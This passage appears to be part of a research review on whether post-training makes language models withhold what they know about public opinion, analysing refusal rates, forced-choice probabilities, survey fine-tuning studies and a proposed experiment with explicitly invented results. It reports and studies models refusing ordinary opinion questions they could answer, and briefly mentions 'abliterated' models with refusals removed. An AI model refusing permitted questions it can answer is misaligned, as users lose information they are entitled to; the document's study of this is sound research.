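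The refused questions also differ from the answered ones, and models might refuse questions whose answers are easy to guess, such as whether terrorism is justified. Zahraei and colleagues therefore compared refusals and answers to the same question, reading the probabilities the same way for both. The gap was 0.025 and statistically significant across the 29 questions (p = 0.025). That is much less decisive than the p-value below 10⁻¹³ they give for the overall difference, presumably because they counted thousands of replies to the same few questions as separate evidence when calculating the latter.

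Comparing replies to the same question doesn't remove every difference. Refusals come more often from cautious models, and answers from models that rarely refuse, which may simply be less accurate. The mix of countries can also differ, and models were most accurate about Palestine, where they also refused most often. Looking at each model separately avoids the first problem, and 19 of the 23 post-trained models had more accurate forced choices than answers. But this brings back the differences between questions. On a measure that uses the whole distribution, only 11 of 17 tuned models did, and a count at least that high would happen by chance about one time in six.

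The forced choices might also score better because they are less definite. When a model is about to refuse, the small probabilities it assigns to the numbers may be more even, which reduces the error when its preferred answer is badly wrong. Zahraei and colleagues argue that a general flaw in the method would affect benign questions as much as sensitive ones, and they found no significant gap on the benign ones. But the models' free answers were least accurate on the sensitive questions, so more even probabilities would help most there.

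Errors in detecting refusals don't explain the gap. Human checkers found that 27% of a sample of replies labelled as refusals contained an answer, often after a long disclaimer. Removing the replies that were probably mislabelled increased the gap slightly, to 0.030.

The average gap in accuracy fell to zero on a wider set of 222 questions, which included all 29 of the original ones. These were the questions that scored high when three language models rated all 864 for sensitivity. On the measures that use the whole distribution, the forced choices were still closer to the surveys, but by about half as much as before. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that suppression affects only the narrow range of subjects that safety training targets. They may be right, but a chance result on 29 questions they chose themselves would also tend to disappear in a larger set.

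Readings for single questions are too unstable to use. Zahraei and colleagues tested this on a version of Tulu 3 8B by reversing the order of the numbered options, which shouldn't matter. The accuracy of the forced choice changed by 0.147 on average, about five times the gap they were trying to explain. They describe these changes as going in both directions, but on average reversing the options raised accuracy by 0.070. They accept that no single reading is reliable. That applies to the paper's opening illustration too, in which 84% of people answer "no" and a refusing model's forced choice puts 88% on "no".

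### Refused questions and wrong answers

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 sensitive questions by how often models refused them and how accurate the models were when they did answer:

- 11 showed suppression, with frequent refusals and fairly accurate answers.
- 9 got ready but wrong answers.
- 9 got ready answers that matched the surveys well.

At most 11 of the 29 questions therefore fit the claim that a model has the right answer and withholds it. Even for these, the label is based on the accuracy of the answers that models did give, so we have to assume they would have been as accurate when they refused. The researchers also chose where to draw the line between wrong and well-aligned answers.

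The contrast between subjects is also less clear than the paper suggests. Answers to questions about LGBTQ+ people and about gender equality had the same average accuracy, 0.58. Only the refusal rates differed, at 42% for LGBTQ+ people and 22% for gender equality. The paper nevertheless presents the LGBTQ+ questions as typical of suppression, because models often refuse them but otherwise answer "reasonably" well, and the gender equality questions as typical of wrong answers.

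The nine questions with ready but wrong answers were mostly about gender equality. Zahraei and colleagues attribute these errors to what the models have learned about the region. Missing or skewed knowledge is a more likely cause than training to support gender equality, which could lead a model to give that view to every citizen it plays. If that training were the cause, asking what the average citizen thinks should help, but the researchers report that it didn't help with these questions.

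Some of the information behind the refusals may also be very general. If a model has suppressed knowledge of Jordan, its forced choice should fit Jordan better than other countries. For most models, the fit to the right country was no better than chance or only slightly better. In their free answers, models gave identical responses for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions when prompted in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English. Like Robbani's probe, the forced choices may mostly reflect how people tend to answer a question and contain little about the particular group.

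Zahraei and colleagues also trained probes to predict differences between countries. The probes had some success in the early layers (R² between 0.06 and 0.14), but R² was negative in the last layers. The researchers think this means the late layers reverse what the model has learned about each country. A negative R² shows only that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, so the information may have been weaker there, or harder for a simple probe to read. They didn't include base models in this test, so the results can't show that post-training was responsible. The researchers conclude that post-training probably both blocks some answers and weakens some of the knowledge behind them.

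Researchers found that they could make a model refuse or answer by directly changing its internal activity. This is evidence that whether a model refuses is at least partly separate from whether it has an answer.

### Asking about the average national

In most of this evidence, the models were expressing a stance or playing a role rather than estimating public opinion. Only the question about how an average Egyptian would respond required an estimate, and even that was for one typical answer instead of percentages.

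In English, models refused fewer sensitive questions when asked about the average national (17.6%) than when asked to imagine being that person (24.1%) or when the prompt gave no nationality (21.8%). For example, GPT-4o mini refused to say, as a Tunisian, how much it trusted people of another religion. When asked about the average Tunisian, it chose 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, close to the survey average of 2.9. The researchers picked this example from cases that turned out well, but accuracy also improved by 0.030 across the sensitive questions. It hardly changed on benign questions.

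The central finding reversed with these prompts. Forced choices at refusal were closer to the surveys than free answers were when models played a citizen, but further from the surveys when models estimated the average citizen's answer. Zahraei and colleagues had predicted this. They think models asked about other people give the good answers they would otherwise withhold, so when models still refuse, it is mostly because they lack a good answer.

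The result is consistent with that explanation, but there is also no sign that models withhold better answers when someone asks what people think. If the explanation is right, safety tuning mostly blocks answers that sound like the model's own opinion or a character's, and users can get much of the knowledge by asking about the population. Models still refused about one in six of these requests. The prompts also improved only the average answer and slightly worsened the match with the full spread of human answers, raising the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.435 to 0.451.

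Post-training doesn't have to make models refuse sensitive questions. GPT-5 refused them slightly less often than benign ones. When asked about the average national, its accuracy on sensitive questions was 0.756, the highest of the 26 models.

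## Attempts to train accurate estimates, and their effect on stance

Comparing finished models can't show whether a model's stance affects its estimates of public opinion, because the models differ in too many other ways. A better test is to train a model to change either its stance or its estimates, then check whether the other changes too. Researchers have trained models to match survey results and to take political sides, but they have almost never measured both the stance and the estimates of the same model.

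### Training on survey results

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of about 70,000 records, each showing how one group answered one of 3,362 survey questions. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), they trained four base models on how 22 American groups, such as Southerners, Hindus and people with incomes of $100,000 or more, answered 3,229 of these questions, all from Pew.

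Each prompt identifies the group and then asks the survey question. The training adjusts the model to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the group's answers and the model's token probabilities:

loss = Σ pₖ log(pₖ ÷ qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the group that chose answer k, and qₖ is the model's probability for that answer. The loss is zero only when every qₖ equals pₖ, so this training directly pushes the model's token probabilities to match the distribution of the group's answers.

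The researchers tested the models on about 500 contentious questions from Pew surveys left out of the training, and on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers.

| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
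| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |

The abstract reports a reduction in error of up to 46%, but the reductions calculated from these figures are 32% to 42%. The remaining errors are about three times the sampling noise, which was roughly 0.03.

The gains carried over to groups that were not in the training data, including all four age groups. People with similar levels of education tend to give similar answers, and after training, Llama 2 7B's predictions showed this pattern too, although the training data covered only two of the six levels. The untrained model's predictions did not show it.

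Much of the improvement may still have come from learning how widely survey answers are usually spread. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the gain, and the large model's lead over the small ones mostly disappeared. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on only each group's most popular answer, its error on the Pew questions fell only from 0.173 to 0.163.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, tested models' predictions for 22 new survey questions on subjects such as housing and transport. Models fine-tuned on data from 2024 or 2025 were better than a model without fine-tuning at predicting which questions would divide people (correlations of 0.43 and 0.44, compared with 0.31). But they were no better at ranking the questions by their average answers (0.64 and 0.69, compared with 0.71). SubPOP's results don't show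 whether its gains would hold on future polls, because most of the Pew surveys used for testing are older than those used for training.

Suh and colleagues did not test whether training changed the models' own stances, for example by asking "What do you think?" before and after. Their base models had no settled stance to measure, but the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which they also trained, would have been a good test. Training reduced its error on the Pew questions from 0.308 to 0.109, almost as low as the base model's, and on the General Social Survey from 0.383 to 0.148, still clearly worse than the base model's 0.121. Survey training therefore corrected most of the mismatch in the chat model's token probabilities.

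Models can also be trained on data other than survey results. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 1.5 million advertisements from Meta's platforms and data about the kinds of people who saw them. Regions with similar advertising audiences also tended to have similar opinions (r = 0.87), and the models matched opinion surveys better after training. The paper treats the audience figures as a sign of what people like, but advertisers choose whom to target, so the models may partly have learned what advertisers believe about each group.

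### Correcting the percentages afterwards

Kambhatla and colleagues left the model unchanged and corrected its output. If a model assigns 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% to four answers, and the survey found 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, they treat these as four pairs of numbers (60 and 25, 20 and 50, and so on). They fit a regression that predicts the survey percentage from the model's, apply it to new questions, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This correction moves the model's percentages towards survey results, whereas the combined distribution in *Speak vs. Know* moves them towards the model's own preferred answers.

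The correction improved the alignment score in 94.8% of combinations of survey, model and method, and the average improvement was 16.3%. Methods that collect single answers gained the most, and their average score rose from about 64 to 85. Scores for written percentages rose less, from 80.1 to 85.1 when the prompt named no group.

Scores rose for some groups and fell for others. The next table shows scores for written percentages, averaged over five models and then over four, excluding OLMo 2 7B, which had by far the lowest scores for these groups before correction.

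| Group | Five models, before | Five models, after | Without OLMo, before | Without OLMo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | 74.4 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 85.2 |
| Central America and Mexico | 74.1 | 84.9 | 81.1 | 84.9 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 | 89.6 | 84.9 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 | 88.6 | 83.5 |
| Very conservative Americans | 76.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Very liberal Americans | 80.7 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

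The prompts used for these scores did not name a group, so the researchers compared one general estimate with every group's answers. Moving that estimate closer to opinion in southern Africa can easily move it away from opinion in northern Europe. For the American political groups, nearly all the improvement came from OLMo. Few of the differences were statistically significant, because each group had only four to six test examples.

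Between one and ten example distributions were usually enough to bring the error close to its minimum. Using five examples instead of the full training set lost at most 2.4 points for any group. However, some of the corrected scores looked like those from a correction that gives every answer an equal share, which needs no examples.

Kambhatla and colleagues did not measure stance and didn't need to, because correcting a model's answers after it gives them can't change the model. A developer can therefore use the method to improve the figures users receive without changing the model's stance. The method doesn't show whether the model's estimates and its stance are connected internally.

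The regression is also not suited to removing a political bias, because it uses the size of each percentage but not the meaning of the answer. If a model reports 30% support for the death penalty when the true figure is 55%, the regression adjusts that 30% as it would any other 30%. It may move the estimate towards 50%, but it cannot detect that the model underestimates one side in particular.

### Training on many distributions at once

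Ordinary instruction tuning usually pairs each prompt with one good answer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on a task description followed by many outputs from the same source, in random order. The outputs might be one person's answers to a series of survey questions, a set of poems or random draws from a range of numbers. The collection has more than 90 tasks, some of which the researchers kept for testing.

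The model learns to predict each output but not the description or the questions. When it predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by giving each possible output a probability proportional to how common it is. For later outputs, it can use the earlier examples to narrow the range. Training goes through the data only once, which makes the model less likely to memorise particular answers.

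They tested the method on seven datasets that were not in the training data. For GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers was:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across the seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. Its advantage over instruction tuning was much larger, but the comparison used token probabilities, which understate how accurate instruction-tuned models can be when they write their estimates as percentages.

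The training data seem to matter more for this result than the long lists of examples. Training on only the first output in each list, which is closer to ordinary instruction tuning, gave an average divergence of 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the full method. The lists helped more with adapting to examples in the prompt.

Spectrum Tuning also worked on instruction-tuned models, lowering their average divergence from 0.228 to the same 0.069. The narrowing caused by ordinary post-training is therefore largely reversible, at least in token probabilities. Because instruction-tuned models already have a stance, this experiment could have shown whether the method changes it, but Sorensen and colleagues tested only accuracy, variety and general abilities. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because the method replaces the chat format with descriptions, inputs and outputs.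 A model that answered "What do you think?" differently afterwards might only have stopped acting as an assistant.

### Training a stance and testing what the model knows

The reverse experiment would train a model to be neutral, or to take a chosen political position, and then ask it what percentage of people hold each view. No published study appears to have done this. Several have carried out the training and then tested only the answers the model gives as its own:

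- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority answers. By changing the mixture, they could move a model from agreeing with Democrats on almost none of the disputed questions to agreeing on 99% of them. On questions covered by the training, the models usually exaggerated whatever imbalance the mixture contained.
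- *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) trained models on simulated feedback from supporters of each party and measured which way their answers moved.
- *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that training on left-coded material about the economy, or even music, also shifted answers about guns and family life.
- *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model to neither endorse nor criticise what users had done. Its replies were neutral 45% of the time on one set of prompts and 96% on another.

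The closest thing to the missing experiment is in an appendix by Dierking and colleagues, who used Pew data to repeat their study of one-sided training. They chose 719 political questions on which more than 65% of very liberal Democrats took one side and more than 65% of very conservative Republicans took the other. They trained one copy of a model to give the liberal group's answers and another to give the conservative group's, and tested whether each copy could match the answers to the groups. Matching requires only a very rough population estimate, of which view is more common in each group but not by how much.

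| Stage | Gives the trained side's answer by default | Matches both groups to their answers | Takes either side when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 13% | 46% |
| After one-sided training | 93% | 33% | 31% |
| After extra training on matching groups to answers | 90% | 64% | 66% |

One-sided training made the models less willing or able to take the other side, but they became better at matching groups to answers. That improvement is weak evidence, because random guessing would score about 25%, and the training may only have made the models better at handling the format.

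In the last row, the extra training nearly doubled the models' success at identifying what each group thinks, on questions they had not been trained on, while their default stance moved by only 3 points. A model can therefore become better informed about both parties and remain almost as partisan as before. But the earlier one-sided training had been intense, so the stance may have been unusually hard to shift. When the researchers repeated the experiment with cultural values instead of political groups, the trained stance stayed above 90% in ten of twelve runs but fell to 35% in one.

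*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared three models with "abliterated" versions, which had been altered to remove alignment such as the tendency to refuse. If alignment had been hiding accurate information about opinion, the altered versions should have predicted survey answers better, but their accuracy fell by 6.1 points for gpt-oss, 2.3 for Gemma 3 and 0.1 for Qwen3.5. The study suggests that alignment may have distorted Gemma 3's predictions, but that model's drop in accuracy is evidence against this. The results don't establish that alignment helps a model estimate public opinion, because altering a model can also damage it in general and the test concerned individual people's answers.

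Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found that post-training preserved Llama 3.1 8B's internal distinction between left and right but stopped it from affecting the output. This makes it plausible that a model's knowledge of what people believe can be separated from the views it expresses, although knowing which views are left-wing is different from knowing how many people hold them.

### An experiment that changes each property in turn

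In a direct test, researchers would train three copies of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model). The model should be an assistant that readily takes sides, because neutrality training can't change much in a model that is already neutral.

The neutral copy would learn to answer contested questions without taking a side. Its training data should contain no poll results and no questions about what other people think. Otherwise, a change in its estimates could come from that material rather than from its new stance.

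The survey copy would learn to write accurate percentages when asked how a group answers a question. SubPOP's method would be less suitable because it trains the model to answer the survey question itself. That is very close to asking for the model's own view, so a change in stance might come only from the similar format.

A control copy would receive the same amount of training on unrelated, harmless material. The control is needed because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks could shift models' scores on political tests. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that training a model to prefer certain sports teams also changed its political answers.

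The researchers would then ask the original and all three copies for their own views and for population estimates. They would use questions that pollsters asked after all the training data ended, including the survey data used to train the survey copy. Bang and colleagues collected 250 suitable questions in about five weeks. If the difference in error between two copies typically varies by 8 points from question to question, 250 questions would give a standard error of about half a point, small enough to detect a change of 1 or 2 points.

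The invented results below show two clear outcomes, assuming that the control copy stays close to the original.

| Model | Takes a side, if separate | Error of estimates, if separate | Takes a side, if entangled | Error of estimates, if entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 8 points | 70% | 8 points |
| Neutral copy | 5% | 8 points | 5% | 12 points |
| Survey copy | 70% | 5 points | 40% | 5 points |

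If a model's stance is separate from its estimates of what people believe, neutrality training changes only the stance and survey training changes only the estimates. Otherwise, at least one kind of training changes both.

Average error alone could miss entanglement. Suppose 55% of people favour the death penalty, and the original model opposes it and estimates support at 40%. If the neutral copy estimates 50%, it is more accurate, but only because its estimate moved when its stance did. The researchers should therefore check whether estimates move away from the side the original model took. They should also check whether the neutral copy's estimates move closer to 50%, for example from 80% support to 60%. For the survey copy, they should check which side it takes as well as how often it takes one, since it might adopt whatever view it has learned is most popular.

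The effect might also run in only one direction, with neutrality training distorting a model's estimates but survey training leaving its stance unchanged. In that case, a developer could train for neutrality and then use survey data to correct the estimates, as long as a final test confirmed that the model had stayed neutral.
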